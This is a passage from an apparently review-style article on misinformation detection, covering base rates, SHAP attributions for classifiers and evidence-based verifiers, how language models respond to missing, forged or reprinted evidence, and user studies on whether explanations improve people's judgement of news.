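Even a good classifier can be wrong about most of the posts it flags if false posts are rare. Suppose 200 of 10,000 posts are false. The classifier catches 90 percent of the false posts and wrongly flags 5 percent of the true ones:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False posts | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| True posts | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
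| All posts | 670 | 9,330 | 10,000 |

Of the 670 flagged posts, 180 are false, or 27 percent.

An attribution could raise this figure if some patterns were more common among the false flagged posts than among the true ones. Suppose a plea to share has the largest SHAP value in 60 percent of the false flagged posts and 50 percent of the true ones, which makes the pattern 1.2 times as common among the false. It then appears in 108 false posts and 245 true ones, and 108 out of 353 is 31 percent. The same calculation in odds is

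$$\frac{180}{490} \times 1.2 = 0.44, \qquad \frac{0.44}{1 + 0.44} \approx 0.31$$

Seeing the pattern changes the probability that a flagged post is false by only four percentage points. For that probability to reach 50 percent, the pattern would have to be 2.7 times as common among flagged posts that are false as among those that are true. For it to reach 90 percent, the pattern would have to be 24.5 times as common. A developer can measure this ratio by having people fact-check a sample of flagged posts, but an attribution does not include it.

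Someone who knows a post's exact score, and not just that it was flagged, may learn nothing more from the attribution about whether the post is false. Suppose that for every combination of features, the score equals the share of posts with those features that are false. Two posts that score 0.30 then each have a 30 percent chance of being false, however different their attributions look, because SHAP calculates the attributions from the same features. If posts with a certain pattern are false more often than their scores suggest, the classifier is using those features poorly and the developer should retrain it.

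Some language models asked to judge news from its text alone have the same difficulty with rare falsehoods. *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (Lai, 2026) tested four leading models on articles from GossipCop. DeepSeek-V3.2 called 17.5 percent of the true celebrity stories fake, against 7.4 percent of the true hard news. For GPT-5.2 the figures were 20.9 and 12.1 percent. DeepSeek also caught 51.3 percent of a sample of fake entertainment stories. If 2 percent of such stories were false, as in the example above, only about 6 percent of those it called fake would really be false. Not all language models have this problem, since Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash called very few true articles of either kind fake, but their low rates of false alarms do not show how many fakes they miss.

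### When style and source are good evidence

Defenders of misinformation classifiers can reasonably reply that style and source are real evidence, though not proof, and that people rely on such evidence constantly. If 60 of a Page's last 100 health stories were false, a reader has good reason to doubt the next one before checking it. In the example of 10,000 posts, a fact-checker who picks posts at random finds one false post in every 50, while one who works through the flagged posts finds more than one in every four. The classifier saves fact-checkers a lot of work without needing to understand any claim.

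The reply is right about choosing what to check. It also justifies some suspicion of a single post, as long as the posts being scored resemble those on which the pattern was measured. In *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, Verma (2026) tested how far the pattern extends in ISOT, the dataset whose true articles all come from Reuters. After Verma removed the agency's name, the topic labels and more than 6,000 duplicate articles, a simple linear classifier still achieved an F1 of 98.1 out of 100. With the 1,000 most heavily weighted words removed, the F1 was 92.6. The difference in style is therefore present throughout the text. It also persists over time, since classifiers trained on one period did almost as well on another.

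On new topics, the classifier's F1 fell from 99.1 to 80.7. Verma found that most of the drop came from a different mix of true and false articles, which made the old threshold unsuitable. With the original mix restored, the F1 was 94.3. The classifier failed on LIAR, a separate collection of short political statements checked by PolitiFact. The three models Verma tested had ROC-AUCs between 0.54 and 0.57. ROC-AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen false item scores higher than a randomly chosen true one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. None of the models was more accurate than giving every statement the more common label. A classifier that had learned to recognise falsity should have done better, although part of the failure may come from LIAR's format, since a one-sentence statement gives a classifier trained on articles little to work with.

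Some patterns reverse from one dataset to another. In one of the datasets that Wan and colleagues examined, 239 of 500 false items were negative in tone, compared with 56 of 500 true ones, so a negative item was about four times as likely to be false as true. In another, 126 of 500 false items were negative, compared with 213 of 500 true ones, so a negative item was more likely to be true. Classifiers trained on the two datasets could give the same negative sentence attributions with opposite signs, and both attributions could be faithful.

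A pattern is also weaker evidence when writers can easily change it. Lai cites Wu, Guo and Hooi (2023), who used a language model to rewrite fake news in the style of reputable outlets, which cut the F1 of leading detectors by up to 38 percent. A Page's record is harder to imitate because it takes time to build, so it will probably stay useful for longer than vocabulary.

Changing their style may not keep honest writers from being flagged. Lai had 50 true celebrity stories rewritten as hard news. DeepSeek called 10 percent of them fake both before and after the change, while the share GPT-5.2 called fake rose from 22 to 32 percent. The sample is small, but the reasons the models gave suggest that they rejected the stories for their subject and lack of sources, which the rewriting did not change. In 85 wrongly rejected stories, the most common reason was that nobody could verify claims about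 a person's private life, and another was that entertainment news is less trustworthy as a genre.

### Models that ignore the claim or the evidence

One possible remedy is to give the model evidence from outside the post. A model called a verifier takes a claim and retrieved texts, and decides whether the texts support the claim, refute it or are not enough to settle it. But a verifier can produce accurate verdicts without comparing the claim with the texts.

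Hansen, Hansen and Chaves Lima (2021), in *Automatic Fake News Detection*, trained verifiers on claims from the fact-checking sites PolitiFact and Snopes, using Google's top ten search results for each claim as evidence. They also tested the verifiers with the claim hidden. On PolitiFact, the language model BERT had an F1 score, which ranges from 0 to 1, of 0.36 with the evidence alone and 0.29 with both claim and evidence. On Snopes, the scores were 0.32 and 0.31. These scores are all low, but a model that had learned to compare claims with evidence should do worse without the claim. Search results for false claims apparently differ in some general way from those for true ones. Hansen and colleagues point out that a model relying on such differences could not classify both "the earth is round" and "the earth is flat" correctly if the searches returned the same evidence. The WHO example has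 the same problem, with the three words in place of the evidence.

Kelk, Basseri and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic Fake News Detection*, suspected that the models were reacting to the emotional tone of the search results. Among other treatments, they reduced the texts to nouns, verbs and adjectives. On Snopes, adding the claim then raised F1 by 0.046, whereas it had made almost no difference before. On PolitiFact, adding the claim did not help after any of the treatments, so tone explains the problem on one dataset at most.

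Newer language models often have the opposite fault and ignore the evidence, because they learned enough in training to judge many claims without it. In *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026) asked models to judge claims against Wikipedia text and cite the sentences they relied on. They then deleted the cited sentences and asked again, repeating this up to four times. A model that depended on its evidence would switch to "not enough information".

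| Verifier | Accuracy with all the evidence | Share of that accuracy left after one deletion | After four deletions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83% | 56% | 32% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 87% | 45% | 22% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 83% | 33% | 5% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash-lite | 81% | 25% | 2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary extra training | 96% | 89% | 89% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, also trained with evidence missing | 96% | 1% | 0% |

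The results after one deletion exaggerate the problem somewhat, because the models had not cited every relevant sentence, so some good evidence remained. Good evidence is much less likely to remain after four deletions, yet Llama still had a third of its accuracy. The two retrained models in the last two rows are equally accurate, but one barely changes its output when its cited evidence is deleted, while the other almost always stops giving a verdict. A model's accuracy therefore cannot show whether the evidence it cites affected its verdict. The model with ordinary training may never have learned to abstain, because Deng and colleagues left claims labelled "not enough information" out of the data.

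A model that relies on evidence can misjudge a claim when the evidence is false. In *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*, Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026) asked seven language models to judge claims from memory, then gave them evidence. For claims a model had judged correctly, they used false evidence, which they made by altering names or meanings in genuine evidence. Qwen3-32B judged 88 percent of claims correctly from memory, but only 45 percent after the false evidence. DeepSeek-v3 fell from 64 percent to 45 percent. When Llama3-8B had been consistently right, false evidence changed its answer 70 percent of the time. When it had been consistently wrong, true evidence corrected it only 31 percent of the time. A version of Llama nearly nine times larger did better in both cases, so current models may also do better than these.

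Doing well on the two tests requires opposite behaviour. A verifier that does perfectly in the deletion test ignores what it learned in training, so it has no grounds for rejecting a well-written forgery. Using that knowledge protects it from some forgeries, but the knowledge includes outdated facts and mistakes. To avoid both problems, someone has to judge whether the evidence is reliable, separately from whether it supports the claim.

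### How to establish that a claim is false

Showing that a claim is false takes five steps, none of which uses the classifier's score: isolating the claim, retrieving evidence, judging how reliable that evidence is, judging how it bears on the claim, and reaching a verdict.

The lemon-water post makes at least two checkable claims: that lemon water reverses diabetes and that doctors were stunned. The plea to share is not a claim. The medical claim needs clarifying, since "reverses" could mean a cure or slightly lower blood sugar.

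Altoe and colleagues automate the early steps by having a language model write ten yes-or-no questions about a claim, five assuming it is true and five assuming it is false. For a claim that Wisconsin was the last state to begin paying a certain benefit, one question is whether any state started later. The system searches the web for each question and summarises the top ten pages, leaving out fact-checking sites and anything published after the claim. A language model then answers each question with "yes", "no" or "unverified", and a small classifier turns the counts of these answers into a verdict.

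Searching for both supporting and refuting evidence matters because the wording of a search affects what it finds. Bakke and Heggelund (2025), in *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, prompted a language model to write a supporting, a refuting or a neutral text about each claim and used these texts to search for evidence. About half of the evidence found from each perspective was unique to it. The final verdicts changed little, which could mean that the shared evidence was enough to decide them. Given the deletion test, another possible explanation is that the verifier did not rely much on the evidence.

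Automated systems are weakest at judging reliability. Altoe and colleagues mostly handle it with a list of websites to exclude, which users can edit, and conclude that journalists need clear criteria for selecting sources. A list like this cannot detect that ten acceptable sites are all repeating one mistaken report. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, found near-copies from another outlet for 18.9 percent of the articles in a sample of 200,000. They then showed language models false claims about invented people, so that the models had nothing to go on except the reports:

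| Model | Accepts the false claim after one report | After three identical reports | After three, with a note that all are reprints of one story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 6% | 71% | 74% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% |

The two smaller models treated reprints as confirmation and ignored the note. Gemini 2.5 Pro took full account of it, but search engines do not normally supply such a note. Metales and colleagues also tried removing the copies before the model saw them. In a test on real articles with inserted claims, this reduced the share of copied lies that phi4 accepted from more than half to 9 percent, while phi4 accepted only slightly fewer true claims. The method does not catch outlets that agree to publish the same falsehood in separately written articles.

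Reliable evidence may not address the claim being checked. A sound trial that found slightly lower blood sugar after a meal with lemon water would share most of its vocabulary with the post, but would not support the claim that lemon water reverses diabetes. The system misses the false statements in *MedFabric* if it retrieves a passage about a different group of patients. *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026) reports that language models' accuracy also depends on how the prompt presents the evidence.

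The verdict has to allow for inconclusive evidence. If nobody has tested lemon water on people with diabetes, the post's claim is unsupported, but calling it false requires other evidence, such as what doctors know about how the disease works.

### Attributions for whole pieces of evidence

SHAP and LIME can also explain a verifier's verdict, with whole sentences or table cells of evidence as the features instead of single words. Bussotti, Baraldi and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Role of Evidence in Data-Driven Fact-Checking*, keep the claim fixed, give the verifier different subsets of the evidence, and record its score for each subset. From these scores, SHAP or LIME estimates how much each piece contributed:

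$$\text{score} \approx \phi_0 + \phi_1 + \phi_2 + \dots + \phi_n$$

Here $\phi_1$ to $\phi_n$ are the contributions of the $n$ pieces of evidence. The intercept $\phi_0$ is whatever the evidence does not account for, including the effect of the claim's wording and the verifier's general tendency to favour one verdict.

Suppose a hypothetical verifier checks the lemon-water claim against a clinical trial and a diabetes charity's advice page. Its score for "refuted" is 0.40 with no evidence, 0.80 with the trial, 0.70 with the advice page and 0.90 with both. The trial adds 0.40 if it comes first and 0.20 if it comes second, so its SHAP value is the average, 0.30. The advice page adds 0.30 or 0.10, so its SHAP value is 0.20. These two values and the intercept of 0.40 add up to the score of 0.90. This attribution is more useful to a fact-checker than a list of words because it identifies two documents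 to read.

Bussotti and colleagues tested the approach on four fact-checking datasets, one of them in two versions. They mixed evidence that annotators had marked as relevant with irrelevant material and checked whether the attributions could separate the two. They computed attributions for RoBERTa, Llama 3.1 70B and GFCE, a verifier trained to select its own evidence as an explanation. SHAP was more accurate than LIME in 62 percent of comparisons. For GFCE, the post-hoc methods beat the system's own explanations in 13 of 15 comparisons. The post-hoc methods were generally better at recognising irrelevant material than at picking out useful evidence.

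These results measure agreement with annotators, so a faithful attribution scores lower whenever the verifier relied on an irrelevant sentence. The same caution applies to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which produced its own list of useful evidence and was the most accurate on four of the five datasets. Bussotti and colleagues note that this does not show that the listed evidence led to its verdict.

The attributions revealed more about how the verifiers reached their verdicts. When RoBERTa predicted "refuted" on Feverous, a dataset of claims about Wikipedia content, most of the score came from useful evidence. When it predicted "supported", most came from the intercept, so the model may have defaulted to "supported" whenever it detected no evidence against a claim. On AVeriTeC, which contains real-world claims, the intercept dominated all RoBERTa's verdicts. Evidence hardly affected GFCE's "supported"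 and "refuted" verdicts on any dataset. Llama used several pieces of evidence, but the researchers used only 100 subsets for each of its explanations, compared with 500 for the other two models, and regard its results as indicative. A large intercept is a sign that a verdict may not depend on the evidence displayed beside it.

Even when the intercept is small and the attribution is faithful, the evidence may be false. If someone had invented the clinical trial in the lemon-water example, the verifier would receive the same text and return the same four scores, so the trial's SHAP value would still be 0.30. The experiment by Sun and colleagues suggests how often this could matter, because a false document that overturns a correct answer has, by definition, had a large effect on the verdict.

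Attributions can also mislead readers when several sources are copies of the same text. Suppose a verifier's score for "supported" rises from 0.20 to 0.80 when it reads an article saying that lemon water cured a patient, and stays at 0.80 when it also reads two reprints. SHAP divides the rise equally, so each of the three texts gets +0.20. The division is correct, but a reader who sees three supporting sources in green is likely to conclude that three reporters confirmed the story. Grouping the copies into one feature before computing the attribution would show a single source with +0.60, which better reflects what the verdict depends on.

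An attribution also cannot include documents that the search never found. If the search misses the strongest trial against lemon water because it is behind a paywall, the trial has no SHAP value, and the explanation does not show that it is missing.

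## Do highlighted words help people judge news?

Highlighted words might help a reader by pointing to a claim worth checking or exposing a poor reason for the flag, but they cannot show that a post is false. Since 2019, researchers have tested whether explanations help by asking people to judge news or reviews with and without them. People often rate the explanations as useful, but adding one to a system's "true" or "false" verdict has seldom made their judgments clearly more accurate. Where it has, people may simply have followed the system more often.

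Suppose a system gives the right verdict on 80 of 100 posts, and a reader follows 70 percent of its verdicts, whether they are right or wrong. The reader judges 62 posts correctly, 56 by following right verdicts and 6 by rejecting wrong ones. If highlights lead the reader to follow 90 percent of both right and wrong verdicts, the total rises to 72 + 2 = 74. But the reader is no better at noticing the system's mistakes, and accepts 18 of its 20 wrong verdicts instead of 14. Accepting wrong verdicts is called overreliance, and rejecting right ones is called underreliance.

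To show that highlights improve people's judgement, researchers need to include cases the system gets wrong and analyse them separately. They also need a comparison group that sees the verdict without highlights, because a verdict alone can make people more accurate.

### Following the system more often

One of the earliest experiments used hotel reviews instead of news. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, Lai and Tan (2019) asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to decide whether reviews were genuine or invented. Each condition had 80 people, who each judged 20 reviews. The highlights marked the ten words in each review with the largest weights in a linear classifier, using darker shades for larger weights. They did not show whether a word pointed towards "genuine" or "deceptive".

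| What people saw with the review | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.1% |
| Verdict | 61.9% |
| Verdict and two similar reviews, one genuine and one deceptive | 69.7% |
| Verdict and highlighted words | 72.5% |
| Verdict and a statement that the system was about 87% accurate | 74.6% |

Highlights without a verdict helped only slightly. Adding them to a verdict raised accuracy by 10.6 points. But the classifier alone was right 87 percent of the time, so anyone who followed every verdict would have been more accurate than any of these groups.

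The published averages are enough to estimate how well people with highlights noticed the classifier's mistakes. They followed 78.7 percent of verdicts overall. If they followed a share $r$ of the right verdicts and a share $w$ of the wrong ones, then

$$0.87r + 0.13w = 0.787 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.87r + 0.13(1-w) = 0.725$$

The first equation gives the share of verdicts followed, and the second gives accuracy. Solving them gives $r \approx 0.79$ and $w \approx 0.74$, so people followed wrong verdicts almost as often as right ones. Lai and Tan report that the difference was not statistically significant.

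Lai and Tan also highlighted words at random. People followed 73.4 percent of verdicts with random highlights, significantly more than with the verdict alone. The real highlights raised this by another five points, so the choice of words had some effect, but so did seeing any highlights at all. People were also more accurate when falsely told that the system was only 50 percent accurate than when told nothing about its accuracy, apparently because any accuracy figure made them more likely to follow the system's verdicts. Adding that this meant "correct 5 out of 10 times" removed most of the effect.

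These results may not carry over to news. Without help, people could barely tell genuine reviews from invented ones, and they had no way to check them, whereas someone reading news may already know about the subject or can look it up. But people also have trouble spotting a system's mistakes outside reviews. In *Feature-Based Explanations Don't Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity*, Carton, Mei and Resnick (2020) found that feature attributions did not help people notice when a classifier had misjudged whether a social media post was toxic.

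### Trusting the system less

Highlights can also make people follow a system less often. In *Machine Learning Explanations to Prevent Overtrust in Fake News Detection*, Mohseni, Yang and colleagues (2020) built an assistant for reviewing news. Participants worked through a queue of headlines with related articles until they had shared 12 stories they believed were true. They could also report a story as fake or skip it. Half the stories in the queue were fake, and the researchers arranged for one in four of the assistant's verdicts to be wrong.

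The researchers analysed data from 201 people in five groups. One group had no assistant, and another saw an assistant's verdicts and confidence. The other three also saw explanations: highlighted words, scores for the related articles and their sources, or both. The scores came from trained models, but the word highlights used attention weights rather than attributions.

Of the stories shared by people who saw all the explanations, 75.1 percent were true, compared with 68.4 percent of those shared by people without an assistant. That difference was borderline statistically significant, and the explanations did not significantly improve on the verdict alone.

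Word highlights had the clearest effect. People who saw only highlights agreed with the assistant at a rate of 0.51, compared with about 0.70 in the other groups. Mohseni and colleagues argue that the highlights helped people avoid overtrusting the assistant by revealing that it relied on keywords. People did learn something about how it worked, since 63.5 percent of this group mentioned keywords when describing its reasoning, compared with 17.9 percent of those who saw only the verdict.

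It is less clear that their trust became more appropriate. Someone who judged every story correctly would agree with a 75 percent accurate assistant about 75 percent of the time, so an agreement rate of 0.51 is further from the ideal than 0.70. The group with only the verdict already underestimated the assistant's accuracy, at 53 percent, and the group with word highlights put it even lower, at 46 percent. These results look more like underreliance than a correction of overreliance.

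Part of the drop in agreement may come from how the researchers measured it. Participants had to click to see a verdict, and a story counted as agreement only if they opened the verdict and agreed with it. People shown word highlights used the assistant less than people shown all the explanations, so some may have ignored it rather than disagreed with it.

None of the explanations of what the assistant looked for made people significantly better at predicting its verdicts, either, compared with seeing verdicts alone. Near the end of the study, Mohseni and colleagues asked participants to guess the verdict on four stories before seeing it. Those with all the explanations guessed correctly 62 percent of the time and those with only word highlights 55 percent, compared with 50 percent expected by chance.

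### The same scores drawn differently

Lim and Perrault (2023), in *XAI in Automated Fact-Checking?*, showed 180 Mechanical Turk workers 12 political headlines, half of them true, with a verdict on each. The workers were split into six groups of 30. One group saw only the verdict. Each of the others also saw one type of explanation, which was either a display in the style of LIME, SHAP or attention weights, readers' comments, or excerpts from other news articles. The study therefore compares styles of display rather than the attribution methods themselves.

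The researchers drew the LIME, SHAP and attention displays as mock-ups, without running any of the methods, and gave all three the same scores. They rated each participant's answer from 1 to 4, with 4 for firmly choosing the correct verdict. The average was 3.49 with the SHAP display, 3.24 with the verdict alone and 3.21 with the attention display. SHAP's lead over both was statistically significant, and no other display significantly beat the verdict alone.

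The scores behind the two displays were the same, so this result is not evidence that SHAP values are more helpful than attention weights. Lim and Perrault suggest that the SHAP display was more convincing because it showed which way each word pushed the verdict, whereas the attention display showed only how strongly. The experiment also cannot show whether people judged the news better or just followed the system, because the researchers measured agreement with the system by comparing people's answers with the truth. Anyone who followed a correct verdict got a higher score, whether or not they understood the display.

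Seo, Lee and colleagues (2024) found in *Reliability Matters* that wording and colour can matter more than the scores. Across three experiments, 2,692 participants rated the accuracy of 24 COVID-19 headlines from 1 to 7. Half the headlines were false, and each false one carried a warning that an AI system disputed it. Some participants also saw a bar chart with scores, invented by the researchers, for the headline's content, source and user comments.

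In the second experiment, some charts had blue bars showing how credible each factor was, and others had red bars showing how false it was. Seo and colleagues used the same numbers for both, typically two low scores and one high one. The red charts therefore made a weaker case against the headline, since the low scores meant that two of the three factors were not very false, rather than not very credible. Yet people believed the false headlines less with red bars, rating them 2.89 on average, compared with 3.22 with blue bars and 3.17 with the warning alone. They seem to have reacted more to the colour and the word "false" than to the lengths of the bars.

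This overall effect did not recur in the third experiment. In the first, where the charts had only blue bars, they did not significantly reduce belief in false headlines. They did reduce belief in true headlines, which had no warning or chart. Seo and colleagues think that people had begun applying the three factors themselves and suspected the system of missing some false stories. A platform that measured only belief in flagged posts would not detect this drop in belief in true headlines.

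### Explaining a warning to people who might share the story

Explanations could also affect what people share, which matters more to a platform than how they rate a headline's accuracy. In *Do explanations increase the effectiveness of AI-crowd generated fake news warnings?*, Epstein, Foppiani and colleagues (2021) asked 1,473 Americans how likely they were to share each of 20 headlines, on a scale from 1 to 6. One group saw no warnings. Another saw a warning on every false headline, from an imaginary system that combined AI with ratings by ordinary people. A third saw the same warnings with a short description of how the system produced them. This description was the same for every headline, so it didn't explain why any particular one was flagged.

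The study measured the gap between people's willingness to share true headlines and false ones. The gap was about 0.27 points without warnings, 0.40 with warnings, and 0.48 with both warnings and the description. The warnings clearly helped, and the description may have added a little. The researchers estimated an 89 percent probability that it had some benefit, below the usual 95 percent standard. The description did not significantly change how much people said they trusted the warnings.

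The imaginary system never made a mistake, so people did better the more they followed it. The result therefore offers some support for explaining an accurate system, but none for explaining one that is often wrong. Some participants who had been shown warnings later reported that they had not seen any, and people scrolling through a real feed would probably miss even more warnings.

Lim and Perrault also asked about sharing, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 2.28 with the verdict alone and between 2.04 and 2.29 with explanations, depending on the type. They found no significant effect, and point to earlier research showing that people share stories largely for social reasons, which an explanation of a verdict does not address.

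### Highlights compared with written reasons

In *Beyond Transparency*, Schmitt, Bezzaoui and colleagues (2025) compared highlights with written reasons. All 406 participants saw a news article, details such as its source and date, and an AI system's rating of how truthful it was. Of these, 133 saw nothing else, 140 also saw highlights and a readability score, and 133 also saw a written reason for the rating.

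Yellow highlights marked claims worth checking, and cyan highlights marked emotional or manipulative language. The paper describes highlights in general as the text that most influenced a model's prediction, but a sentence can be emotional or worth checking without having affected a rating. The readability score labelled the article easy, medium or hard, on the theory that trustworthy sources tend to use more complex language. The written reasons came from the fact-checking site Snopes, where people wrote them using outside sources. The researchers used them to imitate the best explanations an AI system might one day write.

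The experiment therefore tests whether people benefit from displays that look like an attribution or a good machine-written justification. It doesn't test SHAP or any other attribution method.

Participants rated both the highlights and the written reasons as significantly more useful and easier to understand than the basic version, which had neither. Usefulness averaged 6.1 for highlights and 6.3 for written reasons, a difference that could be due to chance. The comparison with the basic version somewhat favours the explanations, because people who saw no explanation had none to rate highly.

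The researchers' statements about accuracy are inconsistent. In the abstract, they write that explanations "do not consistently improve human-AI performance", but also that explanations generally help to increase it. Later, they write that explanations contribute to higher performance, but in the conclusion they write that explanations do not necessarily improve it.

Schmitt and colleagues' data support the more cautious statements. Accuracy is shown only as a plot, without a significance test. It was generally high in every group. The median was higher with written reasons, but results in that group also varied more. Schmitt and colleagues report no comparable gain from highlights. The higher median for written reasons would not show that attributions help, because a reason that cites outside sources gives readers facts about the claim.

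The plot also shows results for journalists, but probably for too few to show how explanations affect professionals. An earlier paper on the same framework, *Evaluating Human-Centered AI Explanations* (2024), describes an experiment with 406 online workers and 27 journalists. If the plot covers the same people, each version had only about nine journalists.

Schmitt and colleagues also warn that explanations can cause overconfidence. This experiment cannot support that warning, because they did not measure participants' confidence or report how often people accepted wrong ratings. They instead cite another of their studies, *The Role of Explainability in Collaborative Human-AI Disinformation Detection* (Schmitt, Villa-Arenas and colleagues, 2024). They say it found that explanations increased trust in an AI system even when the system was wrong, especially among non-experts.

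### Explanations that agree or conflict

A claim's wording and its social context can suggest different conclusions about whether it is true. In *Designing Effective AI Explanations for Misinformation Detection*, Gong, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of showing people explanations of both. The language model GPT-4o wrote a content explanation of each claim, covering features such as emotional language or vague structure, and a social explanation, covering the speaker's job, party and record of accuracy. Neither explanation was an attribution from a trained classifier. Participants saw no final verdict, but each explanation indicated whether the claim seemed true or false.

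In the first study, 213 people judged eight COVID-19 claims. Those who received explanations judged each claim before and after reading them, and later rated the explanations' usefulness from 1 to 7:

| Explanation | People | Accuracy | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44 | 57.7% | – |
| Content only | 40 | 73.1% | 4.39 |
| Social only | 43 | 70.6% | 4.55 |
| Both, in agreement | 41 | 85.1% | 5.74 |
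| Both, in conflict | 45 | 60.6% | 4.84 |

People found conflicting explanations significantly more useful than either explanation alone, but they were about 10 to 12 points less accurate with them, and not significantly more accurate than with no explanation.

Gong and colleagues recommend designing explanations to agree, but the high accuracy in that group probably depended on which claims the researchers chose. Each of the 41 people judged eight claims, and the reported average and standard deviation are possible only if 33 people got seven right and the other eight people got six. Results this uniform suggest that people mostly adopted whatever the explanations indicated. If so, their accuracy mainly reflects how often the chosen explanations were right.

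In the larger collection from which Gong and colleagues selected the claims, GPT-4o's final verdict was right 44 percent of the time when its two explanations agreed and 87 percent of the time when they conflicted. A platform that showed people only explanations that agreed could therefore make them more confident in less accurate verdicts.

The second study had 231 participants and added political claims. People saw one explanation, made a judgement, then saw the other and judged again. The ranges below cover both orders:

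| Topic | No explanation | Explanations agree | Explanations conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | 47.7% | 68.8–73.7% | 31.6–35.4% |
| Politics | 56.5% | 70.2–77.8% | 22.2–29.3% |

Guessing would give 50 percent, so the conflicting explanations led people towards the wrong answer rather than only confusing them. Gong and colleagues left the group without explanations out of their significance tests, but the gap is large for both topics.

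### The results by outcome

The experiments seem to contradict one another because they measured different things. The table compares each explanation with the verdict or warning alone, so it leaves out Gong and colleagues' studies, which had no verdict.

| Outcome | Study | Source of the explanation | Effect of adding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Lai and Tan | Real classifier weights | Rose from 61.9% to 72.5% |
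| Accuracy | Schmitt and colleagues | Marked claims and emotional language | No demonstrated gain |
| Belief in false headlines | Seo and colleagues | Invented scores | Lower with red bars in one of two experiments |
| Sharing | Mohseni and colleagues | Real model scores | No significant gain in the share of true stories |
| Sharing | Epstein and colleagues | Fixed description | Small gain, not significant |
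| Sharing | Lim and Perrault | Mock-ups, comments and news excerpts | No significant change |
| Agreement with the system | Lim and Perrault | SHAP-style mock-up | Rose from 3.24 to 3.49 out of 4 |
| Agreement with the system | Mohseni and colleagues | Real attention weights | Fell from about 0.70 to 0.51 |
| Confidence in one's own answer | Seo and colleagues | Invented scores | No overall rise |
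| Trust in the system | Seo and colleagues | Invented scores | Fell in all three experiments |
| Usefulness | Schmitt and colleagues | Marked claims and emotional language | Rose |

Lai and Tan found a clear gain in accuracy, and Lim and Perrault found one in agreement. Both studies used systems that were right most or all of the time. Mohseni and colleagues' assistant was wrong on a quarter of stories, and their explanations brought no clear benefit. We would expect this pattern if explanations mainly change how often people follow a system, though differences in the tasks could also account for it.

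People can appreciate seeing how a system works and trust it less as a result. In the experiments by Seo and colleagues, the average trust rating was between 0.28 and 0.51 points lower with the bar charts than with the warning alone, on a scale from 1 to 7. Of 133 people who gave usable comments on Lim and Perrault's display, 69 were positive, 36 were negative, and the rest were mixed or conditional. Some found the display simple, while others found it cluttered.

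### Why an explanation can seem useful without improving accuracy

People usually rate an explanation without knowing how well they judged the news. Gong and colleagues revealed the correct answers only after participants had completed the usefulness questions. Mohseni and colleagues gave no feedback after each story, to imitate ordinary news reading. Participants misled by a persuasive explanation therefore had no reason to give it a low rating. Readers on a platform are in much the same position, so a survey or a "Was this helpful?" button cannot replace a test of how accurately people judge news.

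An explanation can also answer people's questions about an AI system without helping them judge the news. Schmitt and colleagues asked participants what else they wanted to know. In the group without explanations, 20.3 percent asked how the AI system had reached its rating, compared with 10.0 percent of those who saw highlights and 8.3 percent of those who saw written reasons. The explanations apparently answered that question for some people. But about 69 percent of participants' answers about how they judge whether news is reliable mentioned the source's reputation, and the most common request was for more information about the source, which highlighted emotional words do not provide.

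Highlights on "stunned" and "Share before they delete this" in the lemon-water post could still improve a reader's decision by exposing a bad reason for the verdict, but only if the reader knew the reason was bad. Most people don't know how often true posts contain a plea to share. An explanation that seems sensible may therefore just make the verdict more persuasive, even if it is not faithful to the classifier.

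More information can also feel helpful when people cannot use it well. In work by Gong and colleagues, many participants who received conflicting explanations said they valued having two sets of considerations instead of one. The researchers suspected that people had picked whichever explanation supported their first impression. Some comments in the second study fit this idea, including one from a participant whose initial belief was "reinforced". However, the researchers found no strong evidence that people in the first study were less willing to change their minds after conflicting explanations than after other kinds.

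To test whether highlights improve judgement, a platform could randomly assign readers to see a verdict alone, with real highlights, or with random highlights. It should then count separately how often each group accepts right and wrong verdicts. Real highlights improve judgement if they lead people to reject more wrong verdicts without rejecting more right ones, and if random highlights do not have the same effect.

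Such a test needs many wrong verdicts. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 74 to 64 percent in how often people accept them, each group needs to make about 330 judgements on wrong verdicts, and more if each person judges several. In Lai and Tan's study, each group of 80 participants made 1,600 judgements, but only about 208 were on reviews the classifier got wrong. A more accurate system requires a larger experiment, unless the researchers deliberately include more of its mistakes.

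## Do written explanations and cited evidence help reviewers?

Reviewers who see highlighted words still have to find out whether the post is true. They can check the claim against a written explanation or a set of sources, and in several experiments both have made people more accurate than they were alone. But an explanation can also lead people to accept a wrong verdict. Showing evidence without a verdict appears to reduce this risk, but reading the evidence takes longer, and experienced reviewers may gain little from it.

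### What fact-checkers want to see

Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein (2025), in *Show Me the Work*, interviewed ten fact-checking professionals from five continents. All ten stressed that a published fact-check should link readers to the sources and tools behind it, and most wanted the same from an automated system. They wanted to know what it had searched for, which sources it had checked, why it had chosen some of them, and which passage supported the verdict. For the lemon-water post, that might mean a list of the search terms, a link to a clinical trial and the page of the trial report that gives the results.

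Such an explanation would help fact-checkers find evidence, but they would still read the evidence themselves. One said she would open every source to check the AI's claims against it. The fact-checkers also preferred original sources, such as court documents and official statistics, whereas automated systems mostly rely on news articles and Wikipedia. A system could therefore describe its evidence accurately but have none that a fact-checker would use.

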